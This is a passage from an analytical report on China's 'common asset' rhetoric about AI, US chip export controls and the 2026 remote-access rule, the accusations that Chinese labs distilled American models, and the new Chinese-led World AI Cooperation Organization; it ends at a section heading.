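Xi means something different again by the "international public goods relating to AI" that he says China provides. His examples are a UN resolution on capacity-building (training, equipment and services that help countries to develop and use AI), China's own plans, and its new organisation for AI cooperation. In the same speech he promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning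 system. These may be valuable, but training places, like chips, are rival goods, because only one person can have each one.

### What would the phrase require?

If China and everyone else took "common asset" literally, they might have to share the models, the computing power or the income, and China would give something up in each case.

Sharing models would mean developers publishing their best weights, or at least offering all countries access on equal terms. China encourages open source in nearly all of these texts but goes no further. In the Action Plan, it asks for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" and wants public bodies to respect patents and software copyrights. The ten San Francisco signatories also limit their protection to "sensitive technologies", so both sides accept that some technology should be restricted. They disagree about who may restrict it and how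 much may be restricted.

Sharing compute would be harder. Chipmaking countries could no longer refuse a buyer for political reasons, which would help China, but China and other countries with large data centres would have to set aside computing time for countries without them. The nearest Chinese wording is in the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, from the 2024 World AI Conference. Its supporters promise to "promote fair distribution of AI infrastructure". They don't define a fair share or name anyone to allocate it, and the declaration isn't a treaty.

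China does not propose a levy on AI profits in the Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration, its 2024 capacity-building plan, the Action Plan or Xi's speech, although a literal reading of its wording might lead to one, modelled on the rules for seabed mining.

In these texts, China mostly says it is willing to help without committing itself to doing so. Many paragraphs of the capacity-building plan begin with "China is ready to", followed by joint laboratories, shared data or help with infrastructure. The plan's firmest promise is to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. A government could ask for a place but would have no right to one.

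The equal right to develop and use AI is the strongest idea in the Initiative. A right to develop AI usually means that others should not stop a country from doing so. It doesn't by itself oblige them to sell that country what it needs. China's complaint against American controls depends on a broader version of the right, in which refusing to sell counts as obstruction. If China accepted that version generally, other countries could make the same complaint whenever China withheld a technology or material from them.

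### Fair access or opposition to American controls?

Some Chinese scholars take the phrase as a principle of fair access. In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, Jiang Tianjiao (江, 2026) of Fudan University argues that AI should be a public resource for common development rather than a tool of competition and monopoly for a few countries. Jiang recommends open-source code and wider sharing of technology to achieve this. Song Yang of Renmin University made a more practical case in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026), saying that cheap Chinese models and methods that others can copy make it easier for poorer countries to start using AI.

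Jiang was writing for an official magazine and Song was speaking to a state newspaper, so neither was likely to question the government's motives. But the settings in which officials used this language give the reading some independent support. Ma was addressing officials from developing countries. *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言* (2025), a Chinese statement to the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, similarly said that a few countries must not monopolise AI's development and governance. Neither occasion was about export controls on chips.

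The other reading is that the phrase mainly serves to oppose American controls. The best evidence for this is the timing. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, three days before the date on the Initiative. China must have drafted the text before that tightening, but the sentence about "unilateral coercive measures" and supply chains plainly fits the controls already in force. In 2026, too, the sharper wording came in answers about rivalry with the United States.

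Western analysts support parts of this reading. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) writes that American pressure "profoundly shapes" how both the Chinese state and Chinese society engage with AI, alongside the country's own history with science. Schaefer sees an ambition beyond removing controls. She thinks the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. In the Deutsche Welle news report *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, Vaid (2026) similarly describes the July speech as diplomacy meant to challenge American dominance. All three are writing about China's strategy, but none of them argues that "common asset" is chiefly meant to counter export controls.

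The two readings are compatible. A rule against exclusion would help China buy the foreign chips it needs and supply its models to others, and China could sincerely favour a rule that suits it. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, thinks the offer of protection from exclusion probably appeals to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. But she doubts that China would keep to its principles when they conflict with its political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. This is the kind of independent development that China, in the Initiative, says it wants for others, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it in Taiwan.

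## How far do American controls keep China out?

American export controls, not the San Francisco Declaration, restrict Chinese companies' access to chips. The first controls came about three years before Pax Silica. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also required a licence for data centres outside China to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The controls make advanced chips hard for Chinese developers to get, but smugglers have moved a great many into China and some legal routes remain. The new rule will probably slow those developers further, although the published evidence for that is mostly forecasts and anonymous accounts.

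The United States also applies its controls to its own partners. On 15 November, the day Singapore signed the declaration, it announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore unless the buyer was American. The ten signatories may yet become a closed bloc, but so far the United States is responsible for most of the exclusion that China complains about.

### What needs a licence, and what may be sold?

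The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls. Exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and BIS normally refuses licences for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It used to do the same for the H200, which is one generation older, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026).

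The conditions are strict. The total processing power of the chips sold to China may be at most half that of the chips sold to American customers for domestic use, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and a list of any remote users in China, Russia and six other places. The chips also face a 25 percent tariff, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

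It is unclear how many chips have reached China this way. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that documents show the administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

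Chipmaking tools matter more in the long run, because a Chinese factory with the right machines could replace some of the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended American licensing to some tools that companies make abroad with American technology. The rule exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but ASML still expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from Chinese sales. Samsung and SK hynix, South Korean companies with factories in China, now need annual licences to bring in tools, according to Introl.

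The United States does not restrict trained models in the same way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November. American companies mostly keep their best weights secret anyway, for commercial reasons.

| What a Chinese company might want | Rule in early December 2026 | What the pending bills would change |
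|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Licence, normally refused | Ban for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips | Licence, case by case | Congress could block a licence within 30 days |
| Less advanced chips | Some sales allowed | Little |
| Large-scale rental abroad | Licence, case by case | Limits set by statute as well |
| Chipmaking tools | Licence for advanced tools, with exemptions for some allies | Tighter limits on allies' sales and servicing |

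### What is Congress considering?

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, but none of the bills is law yet.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips elsewhere.
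- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Partner governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

Since BIS already refuses most Blackwell licences, the ban would change little at first. It would mainly take the decision away from the president, who could otherwise offer China the chips in a trade deal. The MATCH Act would change more. Under a softened version, ASML, the Netherlands' largest technology company, would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. It could therefore come under American rules even though the Netherlands has not signed the San Francisco Declaration.

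Support for such measures is broad. Introl reports that the House passed a separate bill on remote access, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. When lawmakers put the three bills into the defence package in July, China called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### How did Chinese companies rent chips abroad?

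Suppose an AI company in Beijing wants 10,000 Blackwell chips to train a model. It can't import them, because BIS would almost certainly refuse the licence. It can't have a Malaysian subsidiary buy them either. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. BIS confirmed this on 31 May 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

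But a Malaysian data centre company could buy the chips and rent them out. Engineers in Beijing would log in over the internet, upload their data and code, train the model and download the result, while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

Selling remote access to computing capacity was generally lawful until 19 November. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that this was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Shipping a machine or sending software abroad counted as an export, but letting a foreigner use a machine did not. Both opinions long predate large language models.

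Chinese companies made good use of the gap. Data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia compute for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Parekh discusses in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026). Parekh argues that most of what the Journal described was a system the American government had chosen for good reasons. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that one company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

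### What must the data centre do now?

The new rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H200 comes to about 15,800 and a B200, a Blackwell chip, to about 36,000, based on Nvidia's published specifications. A data centre reaches the threshold at around 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The Beijing company's 10,000 chips would come to thirty times the threshold.

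Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), set out what the Malaysian operator has to do:

- Find out who its customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.
- Add together the compute that it supplies to Chinese companies from sites that it has networked to work as one.
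- Get a licence before it supplies more than the threshold, even if it originally bought the chips for other customers.
- If it was already supplying more than the threshold, get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

Companies that sell it chips must also get a licence if they know that the data centre will serve Chinese customers on this scale. Malaysia is one of the rule's five high-risk countries, so exporters need a licence to send any advanced chips there unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

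BIS will decide on applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban. Chinese retailers and social networks can keep renting chips to recommend products and videos, a use that BIS considers less dangerous. A Chinese company could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a large model, which needs thousands of chips exchanging data very quickly, but it could work for serving a finished model to customers.

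Enforcement depends largely on the operator wanting more American chips, so one that already has all it needs has less to lose by breaking the rule. BIS has therefore also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Guo Jiakun's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" fits this part of the rule best, because the United States is telling a Malaysian company whom it may serve from a building in Malaysia.

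The rule is also unusual in that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued it, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. According to the text, BIS uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, which probably explains the same wording in the San Francisco Declaration.

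### Has China's access to compute fallen?

Restricted chips reached China for years despite American controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within American limits.

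The estimate comes from the firm's model of where every AI chip goes, which outsiders can't easily check. But there is little dispute that chips are being smuggled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips were reaching China illegally. Nash reports that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies and that federal investigators are looking into whether others diverted chips.

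The market reacted quickly to the remote-access rule. According to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled, and says Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Banks have put related loans on hold. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. It also cites an index in which the rental price of a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

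A 7 percent fall in one month could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if large customers had to leave. None of these figures measures how much compute Chinese developers have lost. Existing customers have until February, and some may get licences.

### Are Chinese models falling behind?

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. In the worst case, in which it loses all its overseas computing power, it expects that gap to grow to a year or more, anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Business Times. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents its training compute, preferably from overseas providers, and that its next model, Kimi K4, may not arrive until the middle of 2027. A company less dependent on foreign data centres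 would probably suffer less.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but is already late. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and said the new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. The November rule can't have caused the first delay, since Z.AI had fallen behind before the rule could have had much influence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the American government and American AI companies, so it will be hard to say how much of any future delay comes from chip controls.

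Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. This is also a projection. Even a measured gap would reflect differences in money and staff as well as chips, so it would be weak evidence of how far behind Chinese developers would be without controls.

### Have the controls helped China?

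The scarcity of advanced chips gives Chinese developers a strong reason to use computing power efficiently. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American rules. It put the cost of computing time for the final run at about $5.6 million. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

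These are real advances in efficiency if the companies' figures are right, but they don't show that China is better off with the controls. American developers can read about most of the same methods and apply them to far more chips, so efficiency lowers the cost of a given model without necessarily closing the gap with American developers. Chinese companies would also have had some reason to save money even if chips had been plentiful.

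The case that controls help Chinese chipmakers is stronger. When Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei and other local suppliers gain customers who might not otherwise have bought from them. The Associated Press report that Science and Technology Daily cited makes this point. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by training more of their models in China. Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions, warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

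But growing sales don't mean that Chinese chips are good or plentiful enough. If they were, Moonshot could replace its overseas compute with domestic chips without expecting to take twice as long. The controls on chipmaking tools are meant to keep limiting the quality and supply of Chinese chips. They give the United States an advantage until Chinese factories catch up, but the American controls also give those factories more customers and more reason to hurry.

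### Why does the United States restrict the chips?

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from using American chips to train and run models that could support military and intelligence work. The possible uses it lists are making weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons more effective, coordinated cyber-espionage, attacks that disrupt computer systems, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS can require a licence without showing that a particular Chinese company has done any of these things.

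The reasoning depends on AI models having many uses. A model that is good at writing software can also be good at finding flaws to attack, and the owner of a data centre can't easily tell which use a customer intends. The customer could also give the finished model to an army later. If this is right, sorting buyers by their promises would not work well, which is why BIS sorts them by where they are headquartered.

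The drawback is that the rule also covers Chinese companies with no military connection. Xi's complaint in July about "overstretching the national security concept" applies here, and the exemption for recommendation systems gives it some support. If American officials can exempt online shopping, critics can fairly ask why they don't exempt medical research. The likely answer is that recommendation systems need different and less capable models, but BIS would have to defend that distinction application by application.

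American officials also want to stay ahead. BIS writes that the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, whatever the models are for. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to compute for both military and civilian models. Supporters would say that a lead improves security, because the country with the better model can find and repair its own weaknesses first. The lead is also worth a great deal of money to American companies, so Chinese officials have reason to doubt that security is the only motive.

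### Did Chinese laboratories copy American models?

On 8 September the US Cyber Defense Agency accused leading Chinese AI laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of stealing the capabilities of American models. It said such campaigns "form the core" of Chinese AI companies' strategies, according to an AFP reporter who asked Mao Ning about the accusation the next day.

The accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can gain some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop, though it doesn't obtain the model's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American developers forbid competitors to distill theirs, but the law is unsettled on whether breaking that condition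 is theft.

Mao replied that China's AI came from "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and from open cooperation. She asked the United States to "stop leveling false allegations" and said the two countries, as major powers in AI, should cooperate more. In the transcript published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), she did not discuss either company or offer any evidence. She also did not defend distillation as a way to spread knowledge, although a government that considers AI the common wealth of humanity might have.

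The most detailed public evidence on the American side comes from the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three and has not released the account records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind them. The Reuters account of Z.AI's delay is useful partly because it comes from people who know that company. If better safeguards against distillation delayed its next model, Z.AI was probably relying on distillation to some extent. But one anonymously sourced report about one company falls well short of showing that copying is the core of a national strategy.

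Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek has published the most. In material accompanying a paper in Nature in September 2025, it denied deliberately training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that web pages it had collected contained some answers generated by those models. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many models, which lets researchers study how the models work but doesn't reveal their training data. Settling the matter would require the American companies' account logs and the Chinese companies' training data, and neither side has made these public.

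## What does China offer instead?

China offers other governments a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and a programme of training and technical help for developing countries. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed WAICO's founding agreement, but the organisation had not started work. Chinese officials invite every country to join and say members can keep working with anyone else, so on present evidence WAICO is not a closed bloc. But China leads it, and Chinese officials have said little in public about how members will vote or who will fund it.

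### How did WAICO come about?

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping took the idea to the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit and that Xi used the proposal to present China as a champion of multilateral cooperation.

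On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government presented *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper about international institutions in general. At the time, China was stepping up its preparations for WAICO and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on a Xinhua report. Chinese officials therefore seem to regard WAICO as both a technology project and part of a wider effort to give developing countries more say in international institutions.

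Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July, the day before Xi's speech there. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

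Signing an agreement usually commits a government to very little until the government also ratifies it. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision. Xinhua reported that Guo Jiakun told reporters three days later that China was the first country to ratify. The Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had since accepted the agreement too and had instructed its foreign ministry to notify China.

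Chinese officials have sometimes spoken as if the organisation already existed, as Sun Xiaobo did in August and Mao Ning in September. Guo was more exact on 9 November, when he spoke of moving preparations forward and getting the organisation running.

### Who has signed?

Official announcements name only some of the signatories. The table combines several accounts, and the totals are firmer than the lists.

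| When they signed | Number | Countries named |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 29 | China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela; 12 other Asian countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan; 10 African countries, including Ethiopia |
| 30 and 31 July 2026 | 8 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam |
| By 9 November 2026 | 1 | Guo gave the new total of 38 without naming the country |

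The regional breakdown of the first 29 signatories comes from The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Central Asian names come from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of former Soviet states. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists the eight countries that signed at the end of July.

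The countries named in the table have about a third of the world's people, and roughly half of those live in China. No other named member has an AI industry close to China's in size. The members include communist states such as Cuba, Laos and Vietnam, as well as the large democracies of Brazil and Indonesia. This mix gives some support to China's claim that it doesn't divide countries by ideology, but the San Francisco signatories could make the same claim, since they include the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

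The members' public reasons for joining are general. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected its "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry mentioned no project, loan or equipment that Ethiopia expected to receive. Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, to sign, according to a photograph caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Her job title suggests that Brazil may be interested in using AI in government offices, but this is a guess.

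The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and every member of the European Union were not among the first 37 signatories. Accounts of the signing include no reasons from any of them. The American position is easy to guess, because the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He was speaking about global governance in general, before WAICO existed. European governments have supported international rules for AI, so they must have had other reasons. Several would probably have stayed out just because Russia and Belarus were founders.

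### Who will run it, and who will pay?

The agreement has clauses on WAICO's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, according to a CCTV report that Yicai carried on 19 July. Neither that report nor the Foreign Ministry's announcements explain what the clauses require. The announcements also don't give a budget or scale of contributions, or name a head of the organisation.

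CCTV reported that members would follow "sovereign equality" and settle matters by consultation. That sounds like one vote for each country, but it could also mean that every decision needs consensus. Under majority voting, 37 other countries could in theory overrule China. If consensus were required, any member could block a decision, including China, Iran and Dominica. China would probably have the most votes if they depended on contributions.

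China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank a decade earlier, with its headquarters in Beijing. Chinese officials also described the bank as open to all, but China holds about 26 percent of its votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone. Britain, Germany, France and Australia still joined over American objections. The bank had capital to lend, which meant contracts for their companies. WAICO has announced no comparable fund, so a rich country would have less to gain by joining.

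Funding may also matter more than formal votes. If China pays for most of the courses and projects, its officials will have a large say in which ones go ahead, regardless of the agreement's terms.

CCTV listed three areas of work for WAICO. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research, technical cooperation and policy exchanges. The second is industrial, with countries that need AI products using WAICO to find countries that supply them, and members building open-source projects together. The third is support for the UN. RCC also lists two technical tasks, harmonising standards and ensuring that different countries' systems can work together.

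### Can any country join?

Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin said on 18 July that China "welcomes all countries to join", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). Guo repeated the invitation in November. Only the agreement's membership clause could give countries a right to join.

Founding treaties usually either let any state join by depositing a document or require existing members to approve each applicant. If members must approve applicants, "all countries" means all countries that the members accept, and a single hostile member might be able to keep a rival out if approval had to be unanimous. Chinese officials have not said publicly which arrangement WAICO uses.

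Events so far fit the claim. Eight countries signed two weeks after the ceremony, and Guo counts them all as founding members, like those that joined at the ceremony. They include Iran, which is under heavy American sanctions, and Georgia, which has no diplomatic relations with Russia. There are no reports of China turning a state away.

But all these applicants were easy to accept. Taiwan would be the hard case, and it is important because it is home to TSMC. China regards Taiwan as a province, so Chinese officials who invite "all countries" do not mean to include it. When Taiwan applied to be a founding member of the infrastructure bank in 2015, China refused and said it might join later under a suitable name. Pax Silica has also been cautious about Taiwan, which endorsed its principles in a separate joint statement but is not a signatory, according to Tanner and colleagues.

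### What has the capacity-building plan delivered?

China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All in September 2024. It covers digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, education and training, shared data, and safety. In October 2026 the government released a progress report on the plan at a forum in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. In Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), Guo comments on the report but gives no totals for workshops, trainees or projects. The promises in the table come from the 2024 plan and Xi's July speech.

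| Promise | What China had delivered by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | The Foreign Ministry numbered its October 2025 workshop the third; seminars elsewhere may also count |
| 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years | Officials from 37 countries came to one workshop in September 2026; no total for places filled |
| AI application centres with six groups of countries | No opening reported in Guo's comments |
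| A Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries | No figure in Guo's comments |
| A world AI organisation | 38 signatures, with China and Russia first to complete their approval; not yet running |

The first row shows that the ministry's best-known series accounts for less than a third of the target of ten. China may still have met its target, because other ministries, universities and companies also run courses for foreign officials, and the plan promised seminars as well as workshops.

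The September workshop is the best-documented recent example. It ran from 7 to 12 September at Peking University and included discussions, site visits and exchanges, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). A week is long enough for officials to learn what AI could do for a tax office or a hospital and to meet the people who sell it, but too short to learn how to build a model.

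Liu Bin seemed to recognise this when he opened the workshop. He said that capacity-building should not be "unilateral provision" and that developing countries needed the underlying abilities to develop AI themselves. Guo went further in October, saying that every country had the right to possess "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development".

The training places fall far short of that demanding standard. If China divided the 5,000 places, or 1,000 a year for five years, evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main association of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight a year.

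Computing power is even scarcer. Tanner and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel, report that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent. By these figures, China has more to share than any country except the United States, but neither Liu nor Guo offered other countries a set amount of Chinese computing time.

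At the July conference, China's economic planning agency also released a collection of successful AI applications in more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, according to Tanner and colleagues. The collection suggests that some useful work is under way abroad. But it is weak evidence of how well the whole programme works, because the promoter chose the examples, and it may include ordinary sales by Chinese companies.

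### Where does the United Nations fit in?

China says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Sun called the organisation "irreplaceable" in August and praised two new UN bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set the terms for both in a resolution of 26 August 2025.

The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss AI but do not make rules. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, about ten days before the signing in Shanghai, and was open to all 193 UN members. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence and do not make rules either. Its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the science.

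WAICO is separate from both. Its founders say they will follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but it isn't a UN agency, and the General Assembly can't give it instructions. According to CCTV, members will "explore" cooperation with the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. Guterres's attendance at the signing was a friendly gesture and created no formal link.

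The UN may be the main channel, but its process is fragile, which is part of the reason to build another. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, and the panel's mandate lasts three years. Some participants in the Brookings discussion valued the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance. Others found it abstract and thought the way ahead was unclear, partly because the UN is changing its leadership. A permanent organisation with its own headquarters could do practical work that an occasional meeting can't.

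WAICO's priorities also match what governments asked for. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before Geneva. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

China probably also wants more influence. At the UN, it is one of 193 members and the United States takes part, even if it sent only working-level officials to Geneva. In Shanghai, China is the founder and host, and its main competitor is absent. China could sincerely support the UN and still want a second body where it has more control. Its position on extending the Dialogue after May 2027 will be better evidence of its priorities than its praise for the first session.

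### Is WAICO a Chinese bloc?

Tanner and colleagues conclude that China has "ambitions to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Critics could also worry that WAICO would lead its members to adopt Chinese products and rules, which is plausible given the functions that RCC and CCTV describe.

Technical standards would be the most likely route. Suppose WAICO's members agree on how a hospital's AI system should store records and exchange them with other systems. Chinese companies, the strongest developers in the group, would probably write much of the first draft, and their products would meet the standard from the start. Health ministries would then require the standard when they bought software. An American or Indian company could still bid, but it would first have to pay to adapt its product. After a few years the hospitals would have staff trained on Chinese systems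 and records in a Chinese format, so switching would be expensive even without a ban on other suppliers.

Governments and companies from many countries try to shape standards in this way, and China also does so inside the UN system. At a Geneva summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency in July, a Chinese government research institute launched an initiative to pool methods for testing AI models. Common standards can also help buyers, because they let equipment from different suppliers work together. The danger is greatest when one supplier's engineers write the standard and the buyers, like many WAICO members, have too few experts to question it.

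According to CCTV's report, China presents WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. China says joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not bring "unnecessary" limits on its AI development. Guo said in October that China respects every country's digital sovereignty.

This deals fairly well with the charge that WAICO is closed. Kazakhstan, for instance, has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration. It does less to answer the charge that China will dominate, because a country that is free to leave may still find leaving too expensive. The promise to place few limits on members would also make it hard for WAICO to stop one of them from using AI dangerously, and "governance" would then mean little more than advice.

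The objection is still a prediction, since WAICO has issued no standards and run no projects. Its members could reduce the risk by publishing its voting rules and funding sources, and by letting companies from outside the organisation help draft its standards. Chinese officials have not said whether they would accept any of these measures.

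## Does China keep its own AI sector open?

Chinese companies publish the weights of some of the world's strongest models, and developers abroad use these models heavily. The Chinese government is much less open. It licenses exports of rare earths, controls what public chatbots may say and has pressed companies to avoid some foreign chips. It mostly imposes these restrictions alone, so they don't amount to a closed bloc, but several closely resemble American measures that Chinese officials condemn.

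### What did Moonshot publish with Kimi K3?

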